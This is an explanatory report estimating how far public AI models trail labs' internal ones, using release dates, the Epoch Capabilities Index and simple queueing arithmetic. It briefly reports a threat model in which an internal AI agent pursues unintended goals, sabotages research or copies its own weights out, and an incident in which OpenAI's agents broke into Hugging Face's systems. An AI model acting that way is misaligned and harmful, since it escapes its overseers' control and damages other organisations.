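# Estimating how far public AI models trail the labs' internal models

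## What is being estimated, and why the public cannot see it directly

Companies that build general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, usually use a new model internally for weeks or months before letting anyone else use it. During that time, outsiders cannot test the best model in existence, and the companies seldom publish how much weaker the public models are. Outsiders can still estimate this gap from how far the public models are behind in time and how fast models improve, both of which leave some public trace.

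### From training to general release

Developers make a large AI model in two broad stages. In initial training, a neural network learns to predict enormous amounts of text and other data. In post-training, developers refine the network for particular tasks, for instance by rewarding it when it solves a problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence, found that improvements increasingly come from post-training, although more computing power for initial training still helps. Post-training has no natural end, so a company can keep improving a model for months while its staff use an early version.

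Anthropic did roughly this with Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 24-hour window in which Anthropic stress-tested the model's alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) before opening it to wide internal use. Staff then used it widely during the later stages of its development. Anthropic's system card for the model, the technical document that accompanies a launch, has separate parts on the assessment before internal deployment and on reports from pilot use. A chart of programmers' output in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* marks Mythos Preview twice, once for internal access and once for release.

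*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how companies train the public version of a model to refuse harmful requests and add content filters and usage limits before release, while staff often work with fewer restrictions. A release can also be partial. Anthropic launched one 2026 model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block work in high-risk domains such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, does not have those safeguards. The public therefore cannot use Fable 5 to find out what the underlying model can do in biology.

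### Why outsiders can score only released models

The usual measure of a model's capability is its score on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Running a benchmark requires access to the model, which independent testers can get once it is on the market. Users, journalists and rival companies then produce evidence of their own. Internal use produces no such evidence, as Kwon and Casper point out, and information gets out only when the company chooses to disclose it. Internal systems also tend to change continuously, because no customer depends on a stable version, so even a leaked score might soon be out of date.

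Mythos Preview caused this difficulty. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results on 37 benchmarks into a single index of capability. When Todd wrote *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Epoch had not released an official score for Mythos, and outsiders could only estimate it. Anthropic had a score on its own version of the index, which nobody else could reproduce. Todd thought this version probably drew on a larger set of internal benchmarks.

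Some outside evaluators get access to the labs' internal models, but the public may not see all the evidence they gather. Charnock and colleagues record that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models for a risk report in 2026. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic also cut passages from the public version of its risk report on Mythos Preview because they could aid misuse or were commercially sensitive.

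The remaining evidence is mostly testimony. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a November report for the news site Axios, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. According to these sources, both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Some results have also become public. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. This is good evidence that a gap exists, but it doesn't show how large the gap is, because "far more powerful" could describe three months of progress or a year.

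### How internal models became a concern

Early safety policies at AI companies centred on tests before public release, much as carmakers crash-test cars before selling them. In January 2025 METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that the comparison fails, because a powerful model can harm people who never use it. Thieves could steal its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and employees could misuse it. An AI agent working inside the company could pursue unintended goals, sabotage research or copy its own weights to outside machines. Testing just before release comes too late to address these risks, and the risk of theft begins as soon as the weights exist.

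METR also objected that companies developed models in secret and announced them only at release. It asked companies to forecast the capabilities of upcoming models and, at a minimum, to test for dangerous capabilities before using a model widely inside the company. If METR is right, the risk at any moment depends on the best model inside the companies, and scores for public models understate that risk by the size of the internal models' lead.

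Three months later, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by researchers at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gave reasons why that lead might grow. It argued that the most advanced systems will exist first inside the companies that develop them, and that some may never be released. A company may gain more from using a model to do AI research than from selling access to it. And if the first company to reach human-level AI takes most of the reward, companies have a reason to withhold their best models, because selling access helps competitors catch up. The paper acknowledged that its public evidence was limited. That evidence included GPT-4, which OpenAI had in-house for six months before release.

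Researchers in the field lean the same way, with plenty of dissent. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025, from AI companies, universities and elsewhere. One topic was whether companies would publicly deploy models capable of meaningfully speeding up AI research. Of the 20 who clearly addressed it, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release. The other six gave more qualified answers, for example that it would vary by company. (The study's abstract has a higher figure, 17 of 25, for a looser expectation: that companies or governments would increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research skills for themselves.)

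Competitive advantage came up in 12 transcripts as a reason to hold models back, and scarce computing power in 10, since a chip that serves customers is not available for research. Money came up in 10 transcripts as a reason to release models, because companies need revenue and have investors to satisfy. One PhD student expected a company to train a large model, never release it, and sell cheaper models trained to imitate it. The public would then see a steady flow of new products, but a gap would persist.

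The sample was not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many found through papers and workshops on self-improving AI and others recommended by earlier participants, so the proportions are weak evidence about AI researchers in general. The question has since become less hypothetical. Mills reported that by November 2026, people inside Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

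### Defining the frontiers, the lag and the gap

Writers disagree about what "internal" means. Stix and colleagues count a deployment as internal when a system is available only to the organisation that developed it, and Kwon and Casper use nearly the same wording. Charnock and colleagues object that this leaves out models that customers can also use, even though a publicly available model that writes a company's training code with little supervision raises the same questions about autonomy and control as a secret one. They instead count a model as internally deployed if the company uses it for "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure. They prefer to call models that nobody outside the company can use "unreleased models".

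Comparing capability can avoid most of this, because the comparison depends only on who can use which models. The *internal frontier* is the most capable model that staff at any AI company can use at a given moment, released or not. The *public frontier* is the most capable model that the general public can use at that moment, which excludes models open only to trusted partners, such as Mythos 5. Staff can use public models too, so the internal frontier is never below the public one. The two frontier models may come from different companies, so a company's secret model does not widen the gap if it only equals a rival's public model.

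Release delay and lag are easy to confuse. A model's *release delay* is the time between its wide internal availability and its general release. The *lag* on a given date is how long ago the internal frontier first reached the public level on that date. Suppose staff get a new best model on 1 March and the public gets it on 1 June. The release delay is three months, and so is the lag on 1 June. If nothing better reaches the public by 1 August, the lag has grown to five months, but the release delay is still three. The lag can also keep growing behind a model that is never released and so has no release delay.

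The *capability gap* is the internal frontier's score minus the public frontier's score at the same moment and on the same scale.

### The basic calculation

The method multiplies a speed by a time:

capability gap = rate of progress × lag

If models gain one point a month on some index, the best public model scores 160, and the lag is four months, then the best internal model first reached 160 four months ago and now scores 164. The gap is four points.

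The rate needs a unit, and there are three main candidates. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Todd consulted, is Epoch AI's single scale for models, fitted to their results on many benchmarks. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Effective compute is the computation used to train a model, multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better methods since a base year. Time horizons and effective compute tend to grow by a percentage rather than a fixed amount, so the gap is easier to state as a ratio on those scales. If a quantity doubles every four months, a four-month lag is a factor of two.

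Put this way, the formula is hard to dispute. The gap is whatever the internal frontier has gained since it passed today's public level, and that gain equals its average monthly pace times the number of months. (Real models arrive in jumps, which makes the equality approximate.) The trouble is that outsiders cannot observe the pace inside the companies, so they substitute the pace of released models. The estimate then rests on four premises, each of which later sections test:

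1. Outsiders know the lag. Companies give dates of internal access for only some of their models, and pilot use by a few staff can begin before wide use.

2. Outsiders know the rate of progress. They have to fit it to the scores of released models, and the answer depends on which models and which period they choose.

3. The rate holds inside the company. If internal models are speeding up the company's own research, the true pace may be higher than the public record suggests. It may also be lower. When a company has just released the best model anywhere and no company has anything better in-house, the gap is zero, however long the lag.

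4. The scale means the same for both models. Staff may run a model with fewer safeguards, more tools and more computing power per answer than customers get, and any of these can change its score. Internal scores may also come from a different test altogether: Anthropic's version of the ECI, known as the AECI, covers its unreleased models, but a point on it need not equal a point on Epoch's.

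## How long models are held back, and what that says about a given moment

The calculation needs a lag, which companies do not publish. But some give the date their staff got a particular model, and that model's release date is public. The time between the two dates is the release delay, and most estimates of the gap start from it.

### Which dates to count from

A model can have up to five release milestones: the end of training, first use by any employee, wide availability inside the company, access for selected partners, and general release. The order varies, and some models never reach general release.

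Claude Mythos Preview was held back for weeks or months, depending on what counts as release. Anthropic opened an early version to its staff on 24 February 2026. On 7 April it announced the model and gave it to a small number of organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. If partner access counts as release, the delay was six weeks. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post from late June, does not count access for a few partners as public deployment, so it put the delay at four months "and counting". On 9 June Anthropic released the model's successor, Claude Fable 5, which was at least as capable in most fields, so the public waited fifteen weeks for that level of ability.

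The length of the delay also depends on the start date. Anthropic kept training Mythos Preview after staff first had access to it. Staff first received an earlier "snapshot", or saved copy of the model, than the final one from the end of training, on which Anthropic ran most of the tests in its system card. Counting from the end of training would therefore give a delay of less than six weeks to the partner launch.

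Older models finished initial training before their release, often long before. OpenAI finished GPT-4's initial training in August 2022 and released the model about seven months later, in March 2023. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic had released a model under that name in June 2024 and an improved version in October. His remark implies a delay of two to five months if he meant the June model, or six to nine months if he meant the October one.

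The release delay runs from wide internal availability to general release, the period when a company's staff have a model that the public lacks. The start date can be unclear. OpenAI, for example, now gives some staff restricted access to a new model before opening it to the rest. A company can also shorten the measured delay without releasing a model any sooner, by reviewing it for longer before staff get it. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview was too short to matter, but a review of several weeks would make the measured delay misleadingly short.

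### Release delays in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI has not published the date when its staff began using GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. *GPT‑6 Astra*, an OpenAI page for business customers, says only that staff received the model "weeks before launch". Other OpenAI documents narrow this down. *Research acceleration* (2026) includes a chart of computing power that shows training experiments on Astra-class models between 20 July and 6 August. On 7 August, OpenAI called Astra an upcoming model in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and described tests from the previous few days.

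According to OpenAI's data, the median researcher's use of AI agents stayed near $150 a day until July and then climbed steeply to about $600. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) guessed that the climb began when employees got access to Astra, in late July. Astra's price gives his guess some support. OpenAI valued this usage at what outside customers pay, and Astra costs them between 1.7 and 2 times as much per token (a short piece of text) as the previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, so switching to Astra would have raised the figure even if researchers did no more work with it. But OpenAI had also launched a mode of GPT-5.6 on 9 July that runs four agents at once, and that could have raised the figure too.

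OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) suggests a later date for wide availability inside the company. It describes an initial period of restricted deployment before staff could use Astra more broadly as a coding agent. OpenAI tightened its security rules for the model on 7 August, and if the restricted period came after that, most staff may not have had Astra until mid-August. General release came in early September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations got the model on 3 September and that paying customers would follow within days. The release delay was therefore between three and six weeks.

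Less is documented about how long GPT-5.6 was held back. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), about 20 companies, each approved by the US government, got a preview on 26 June. General release followed thirteen days later, on 9 July. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) mentions an "internal testing period" but gives no dates for it. The period was long enough for OpenAI to find that the average researcher generated more than twice as much text per day with the model as at the peak for GPT-5.5, but that could mean a fortnight or two months.

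The dates when outside testers received models also give a minimum for how long a lab had each model before release, since staff may have had it long before any outsider did. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a collection of such cases, records that METR received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before the release on 7 August. METR received GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and sent OpenAI preliminary findings ten days later. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

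Anthropic describes the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as a new one, so the time Fable 5 was held back should not be counted from 24 February, when Mythos Preview went to staff. Fortune (2026) described Fable 5 as a version of Mythos with the same underlying capabilities and more safeguards, which would suggest that earlier start. Staff must have received the new model some time before 9 June, but the launch documents give no date.

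| Model | Wide internal use | Selected partners | General release | Release delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | by 10 July 2025 at a guess (outside testers had it then) | none known | 7 August 2025 | probably 4 weeks or more |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | none by late June 2026 | over 4 months, unfinished |
| Claude Fable 5 | unknown | 9 June 2026 (as Mythos 5) | 9 June 2026 | unknown |
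| GPT-5.6 Sol | unknown | 26 June 2026 | 9 July 2026 | probably 13 days or more |
| GPT-6 Astra | late July to mid-August 2026 (estimated) | 3 September 2026 | early September 2026 | about 3 to 6 weeks |

Only Mythos Preview has a firm start date, and it has no end date. The table also doesn't show how long Google holds back its Gemini models, and that time may differ from its rivals'.

### Two rules of thumb

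People who follow the companies closely tend to use one of two rough estimates of how far internal models are ahead of public ones. The lower is two to six weeks for an update to an existing model and one to three months for a newly pretrained model (one trained from scratch). The higher is about six months.

In an online discussion after GPT-5's launch, one participant questioned whether six months was a good estimate. Another replied that internal models were sometimes several months ahead on important benchmarks, but not six months ahead in general. They gave the example of an internal OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad well before any public model was as good at such problems.

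The cases with known dates favour the lower figures. Astra was probably newly pretrained, since OpenAI credits some of its better behaviour to changes in its pre-training data. Its delay of three to six weeks is at or just below the bottom of the range for such models. Fable 5 was released fifteen weeks after Mythos Preview became available inside Anthropic, slightly over the three-month limit. The minimum delays for GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 fit either rule. No model in the table took six months to get from staff to the public, although Mythos Preview may turn out to have taken longer.

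A six-month gap looks more reasonable if we count from a different start date. GPT-4 took about seven months to go from the end of initial training to release, and one reading of Amodei's remark allows up to nine months for Sonnet. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from people counting from different events. Companies' habits may also have changed since GPT-4, which came out when OpenAI had less competition and less experience preparing models for release.

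Another six-month figure appeared in September 2026, but it describes OpenAI's product schedule rather than the gap between internal and public models. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026), a newsletter piece, quotes a post by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product, Codex. Sottiaux wrote that Astra was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage while it was not generally available, and that productivity had risen so much that the team had brought some plans forward by six months. A team could gain six months on its plans from a model only a few weeks ahead of the public's, if the model is good at the team's work.

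### From a typical delay to the gap on a given day

Suppose that outsiders knew the release delay exactly. They would still not know the gap on any particular date, because models arrive in steps.

In an imaginary industry, staff get a new best model every three months, each one 4 points better than the last on some index, so progress averages 4/3 points a month. The table follows this industry for six months, starting on the day staff get model 3. It shows what happens if the public gets each model two months after staff do, and if the public waits five months.

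| Months | Staff's best model | Public's best, 2-month delay | Gap | Public's best, 5-month delay | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | model 3 | model 2 | 4 points | model 1 | 8 points |
| 2 to 3 | model 3 | model 3 | 0 points | model 2 | 4 points |
| 3 to 5 | model 4 | model 3 | 4 points | model 2 | 8 points |
| 5 to 6 | model 4 | model 4 | 0 points | model 3 | 4 points |

With a two-month delay, the gap is 4 points for two months out of every three and zero for the third, which averages (4 × 2) / 3, or 2.67 points. With a five-month delay, the gap is 8 points for two months and 4 points for one, which averages 6.67. Both averages equal the rate of progress, 4/3 points a month, multiplied by the delay.

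The figures match because each model adds its 4 points to the gap for exactly as long as the company holds it back. A two-month delay adds 8 "point-months" per model, and dividing that by the three months between models gives an average gap of 2.67 points. This is an instance of Little's law from queueing theory, which states that the average number of customers in a shop equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time they stay. Here the customers are points of capability, and their stay is the time between reaching that capability inside the company and releasing it.

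In the two-month case, the gap averages 2.67 points, but on a random date it has a two-thirds chance of being 4 points and a one-third chance of being zero. An estimate for a particular date can therefore be much more accurate than the average if it accounts for recent events. The gap is probably below average if a major release came last week and nobody has reported a better model in-house, and probably above average if the last big release was three months ago.

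#### Delay and lag give different answers

The formula in the previous section uses the lag, which is longer on average than the delay. In the two-month case, staff have had model 3 for two months when the public gets it, so the lag starts at two months. It grows to five months by the next release, three months later, and averages 3.5 months. In the five-month case, the lag grows from five months to eight and averages 6.5.

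Multiplying the average lag by the rate gives 4.67 points in the two-month case, which is 2 points too many. The excess is half of one 4-point step, and it is the same in the five-month case. It comes from assuming that internal progress is continuous. In the example, staff get model 3 and then see no improvement for three months, but the formula adds 4/3 points for each of those months.

How much this matters depends on how internal models improve. If staff get a slightly better version every week, the steps are tiny and the lag formula is nearly right. If a company gives staff one finished model at a time, an estimate based on the lag is too high by about half a typical step. The truth is probably in between, since Anthropic's staff started with an early version of Mythos Preview, which then improved.

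The distinction may also settle part of the argument about six months. "Internal models are six months ahead" is a claim about lag, while "companies release new models after one to three months" is about delay. With a two-month delay and a new model every three months, the lag reaches five months just before each release, so both claims could be nearly right even though they seem to conflict.

#### Uneven models and several companies

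Real models differ in how much they improve and how long companies hold them back. If the biggest improvements are also held longest, using the simple average delay underestimates the average gap. Suppose staff still get a model every three months, but the models alternate between a 6-point improvement held for three months and a 2-point improvement held for one. The rate is still 4/3 points a month and the average delay is still two months, which suggests an average gap of 2.67 points. The actual average gap is (6 × 3 + 2 × 1) / 6, or 3.33 points. Weighting each delay by the size of the improvement gives the correct result.

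This probably applies to 2026. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a larger jump in capabilities than most earlier releases, and said this was why it did not release the model generally. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company delayed Astra by several weeks because of the model's hacking ability. An average that weights these models the same as minor updates will understate the gap.

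Competition works in the other direction, since holding back a model adds nothing to the gap if a rival already sells one as good. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 58.9 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, and Fable 5 scored 59.9. Fable 5 was publicly available for the last eight days of Sol's preview, so by this measure OpenAI's delay added nothing to the gap during those days. But Sol beat Fable 5 by 13 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, so by that measure the delay did add to the gap.

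The public frontier can move backwards. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) reported that on 12 June, three days after launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 went offline and returned on 1 July. The next-best public model in OpenAI's comparison, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 55.7 on the Artificial Analysis index, so the public frontier dropped by about 4 points although no model had changed. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff, but not its staff who were US citizens. An estimate of the gap on 20 June would have had to account for the shutdown, which an average of release delays could not have predicted.

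Companies sometimes pause development and release together, and a longer wait doesn't widen the gap if nothing improves inside the company. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It also held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra until 28 August. So progress was probably slower than usual for a few weeks of Astra's delay.

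But the slowdown was only partial. In the week after OpenAI restricted work on Astra, the computing power going to experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but the amount going to other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. OpenAI interpreted this as researchers finding other uses for the chips. It is unknown whether those other experiments advanced the internal frontier.

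### Three biases in the record

#### Unreleased models are missing

An average of past release delays leaves out the models that are still inside the companies, often the ones that matter most, because nobody yet knows how long they will be held back. Suppose a company's staff received ten models a year ago, and the company released nine of them after one month each and still holds the tenth. The average delay for the released models is one month. Counting the tenth at twelve months raises the average to 2.1 months, which is still too low because that model has not yet been released. Statisticians call such a case censored, and the standard practice is to keep it in the data as "at least twelve months".

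Mythos Preview is a censored case, and OpenAI provided another within days of launching Astra. On 8 September it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In the post that Liberty reproduced, OpenAI credited an unreleased "next-generation model" that was "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", and in a later article it again credited an internal model. A list of completed delays made that week would have included Astra, at three to six weeks, but not the stronger, unreleased model.

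The announcement is also relevant to the stepwise example, in which a two-month delay closes the gap for one month in every three. The gap did not close in September 2026, because OpenAI already had a better model than Astra, the best it had ever released widely. So the industry may look more like the five-month case, where the gap shrinks at each release but never closes. The size of the gap is hard to judge from the proof, because OpenAI used roughly ten thousand agents at once, and their number may explain some of the achievement.

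This bias is limited because the public may get another model that is equally good. The public got a match for Mythos Preview sooner in some fields than in others. In OpenAI's comparison, Mythos Preview scored 77.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, and Fable 5 scored 80%. The public had therefore caught up in ordinary coding by 9 June, but not in cybersecurity, because Fable 5 passes cybersecurity requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack, Mythos Preview scored 74.2% and Opus 4.8 scored 40%. GPT-5.6 Sol came close to Mythos Preview in July, with 73.5%, but OpenAI tested it with fewer safeguards than ordinary customers get.

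The most useful figure for an unreleased model is therefore the time until the public can use *any* model that is as good. For Mythos Preview, that was at most fifteen weeks in coding and longer in hacking.

#### The released model may be a weaker relative

Anyone who measures a release delay assumes that the public eventually gets the same model that staff had. Sometimes the public may get only a cheaper imitation, as one of Field and colleagues' interviewees predicted. If outsiders treat the imitation's release as the day the public caught up, they measure too short a delay and underestimate the gap.

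This is hard to detect from outside, since companies rarely explain how a product relates to the models behind it, and the names help little. GPT-5.6 came in three sizes, called Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI gave free users of its coding and work tools Terra, while paying customers could choose Sol. On OpenAI's own measure of how well a model does AI research, Sol scored 57.9%, Terra 56.3% and Luna 41.9%. Sol is the right size to use for the public frontier, though on this measure using Terra instead would make little difference, while using Luna would make a large one.

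Anthropic reported that Fable 5's scores are broadly comparable to those of Mythos 5 wherever the extra safeguards are not triggered. Its release therefore closed the gap with Mythos 5 for most kinds of work, but the delay continued for the most dangerous kinds, in biology and cybersecurity.

#### Training continues after staff get the model

The third bias makes estimates of the gap too high when outsiders assume that staff had the released model's measured ability from the first day. Post-training can continue while staff use a model, so the public may get a better version than the one staff started with.

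In the stepwise example, suppose each new model is only 2 points better than the last one when staff receive it, then gains the other 2 points steadily over the two months before release. While the company holds it back, the gap rises from 2 points to 4 and averages 3. Over the whole three-month cycle, the gap averages 2 points, a quarter less than the 2.67 in the simple version. The two frontiers improve at the same long-run rate as before.

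Something similar probably happened with Mythos Preview. Its published scores are for the final version, and the version staff first used may have been noticeably worse. Testers' records suggest the same pattern at OpenAI. A Microsoft team examined several successive versions of GPT-5 before its release, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, and SecureBio tested two versions of GPT-5.5. How much the models improved between versions is not public, so outsiders cannot simply subtract that improvement from the published scores.

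This bias probably cancels only part of the other two. Training done after staff start using a model can lower the estimate for that model by no more than the improvement it produces, and most of the known delays last only weeks. A missing model can distort the estimate much more, because a company can keep it for as long as it likes and build the next one on it.

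## Converting the lag into benchmark points

An outsider who has settled on a lag of, say, four months still has to work out how much models improve in that time. Percentage scores on a well-known benchmark are a poor measure of this, because the same four months can add one percentage point or seventeen, depending on how hard current models find the benchmark.

### Why percentages convert badly

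On a new and very hard benchmark, the best models get nearly everything wrong, and a somewhat better model would too. Scores climb quickly once models can handle a typical question, then more slowly when only the hardest questions are left. A graph of score against capability is S-shaped, flat near 0% and 100% and steep in between.

The standard formula for this shape is the logistic function. Under it, each equal step in capability multiplies the odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, by the same number. Suppose the odds on some benchmark double every four months. If a public model scores 50%, its odds are 1 to 1, so an internal model four months ahead has odds of 2 to 1 and scores 67%. If the public model scores 98%, its odds are 49 to 1, so the internal model has odds of 98 to 1 and scores 99%.

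| Public model's score | Score of a model four months ahead | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.9% | 1.9 |
| 20% | 33.3% | 13.3 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 80% | 88.9% | 8.9 |
| 98% | 99.0% | 1.0 |

The lag is four months in every row, but someone who saw only the last row might conclude that the internal model was hardly any better. Estimating the lag from scores is also difficult because the same score gap can correspond to different lengths of time. On this benchmark, a lead of one percentage point means about four months if the scores are 98% and 99%, but about a week if they are 50% and 51%.

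Choosing a benchmark on which both models score near the middle helps only for a while. According to Epoch AI's *interpreting eci*, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models get close to full marks. Testers then move to a harder benchmark, and percentages on the two are not comparable.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes this as "stitching" benchmarks together. The statistical method comes from educational testing, where examiners compare students who took different exams. If enough students took both exams, examiners can use their results to work out which exam was harder and compare all the students.

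Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model one number, its capability, and each benchmark two. A benchmark's difficulty is the capability a model needs to score 50% on it. Its slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point. The three numbers predict a score through the logistic function:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

If capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the formula gives a score of 50%. A more capable model should score higher, and a less capable one lower.

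Epoch's software estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the scores it has collected. The method is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each number. Epoch publishes the average of that range as a model's ECI, along with an interval that has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the statistical model is right. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify for the index, because scores near the ends of the curve provide little information about capability. Outsiders therefore cannot place an internal model on the index from one or two leaked results.

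The software gets no information about when a model came out or how much computing power went into it, so any steady rise over time must come from the scores themselves. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found a steady, roughly linear rise.

The formula depends only on the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. Doubling them all and halving the slopes would also leave the scores unchanged. Epoch therefore sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale originally fixed the freezing and boiling points of water. One ECI point is a twentieth of the distance between these two models, which came out just under 14 months apart.

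#### What a point is worth

How much one ECI point raises a score depends on the benchmark. Epoch compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. Near the middle of the curve, one ECI point adds about 5 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 2 on WeirdML. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

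Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a single ECI value means nothing without another for comparison. It also describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability*, an essay on the measurement of AI, disputes this kind of claim by comparing the ECI to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. On this view, the equal intervals come from the statistical model's assumptions.

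The objection is sound, but it has limited effect here because a lag of a few months covers only a short stretch of the scale, and the conversion needs progress to be steady only over that stretch. It matters more for comparing a five-point gap in 2026 with a five-point gap in 2023. Points also don't translate directly into usefulness. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of the ECI. Five more points might be enough for an internal model to meet that standard, or it might still fall short.

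#### How precise the scores are

The uncertainty intervals for frontier models' scores are wide compared with the gaps outsiders want to measure. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all scored within 1.5 points of Fable 5, so it is unclear from these scores which of the four was best.

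The difference between two frontier models' scores is probably more certain than their separate intervals suggest. Each interval describes a model's position relative to the two anchors. If the distance between the anchors is slightly wrong, all models above 150 move up or down together, and the gaps between them change much less. GPT-5.1, which scored almost the same as the GPT-5 anchor, has an interval only 2.3 points wide.

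Scores also change when Epoch adds new data and refits the index. GPT-5.2 had 153 in September 2026, but a later version of Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page lists 155. Anyone subtracting one score from another should take both from the same version of the index, because a refit could otherwise look like more than a month of progress.

### Fourteen points a year

To measure the rate of progress, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the scores of 13 models, each of which was the top scorer when it came out. The first is o1-mini, from September 2024, and the last is Fable 5, from June 2026. The line rises 14 points a year, or about 1.17 points a month.

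The starting date matters because o1-mini was one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best models without this ability, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, improved by only 6 points a year. At that rate, a four-month lag would be worth 2 points instead of 4.7. Smaller changes to the starting date make little difference. One outside analysis started its trend line in April 2024 and found a rise of about 15 points a year, or 5 points for a four-month lag.

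The table converts three lags into points, at 14 points a year. The last two columns convert those points back into percentages on the two benchmarks Epoch uses as examples, assuming a public model that scores 50% on both.

| Lag | Gap in ECI points | Internal model's score on ARC-AGI | Internal model's score on WeirdML |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 56% | 52% |
| 4 months | 4.7 | 73% | 59% |
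| 9 months | 10.5 | 90% | 70% |

GPT-5.2 Pro came out four months after GPT-5 and scored 5 points higher. With a four-month lag, the labs' internal models would be about as far ahead of the best public model as GPT-5.2 Pro was ahead of GPT-5.

If internal models improve in steps, these gaps are too large by about half a step, as in the earlier example. The 13 models on Epoch's line were 2.2 points apart on average. If internal models improve in steps of the same size, the correction is about 1.1 points, which lowers the average gap for a four-month lag from 4.7 points to about 3.6.

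Individual models also score above or below the trend line. For a record-setting model released on 9 June 2026, Epoch's 90% prediction interval ran from 159 to 167, a range equal to nearly seven months of progress. That spread comes from both error in the scores and real differences between models. Even if outsiders knew the exact lag, their estimate of a particular unreleased model's score could easily be wrong by 3 or 4 points.

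#### Has the figure changed since September?

Epoch's line ends before the autumn's releases, but the first of them, GPT-6 Astra, fitted it well. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra a score of 166, and the line, extended to the first week of September, predicts 165.3.

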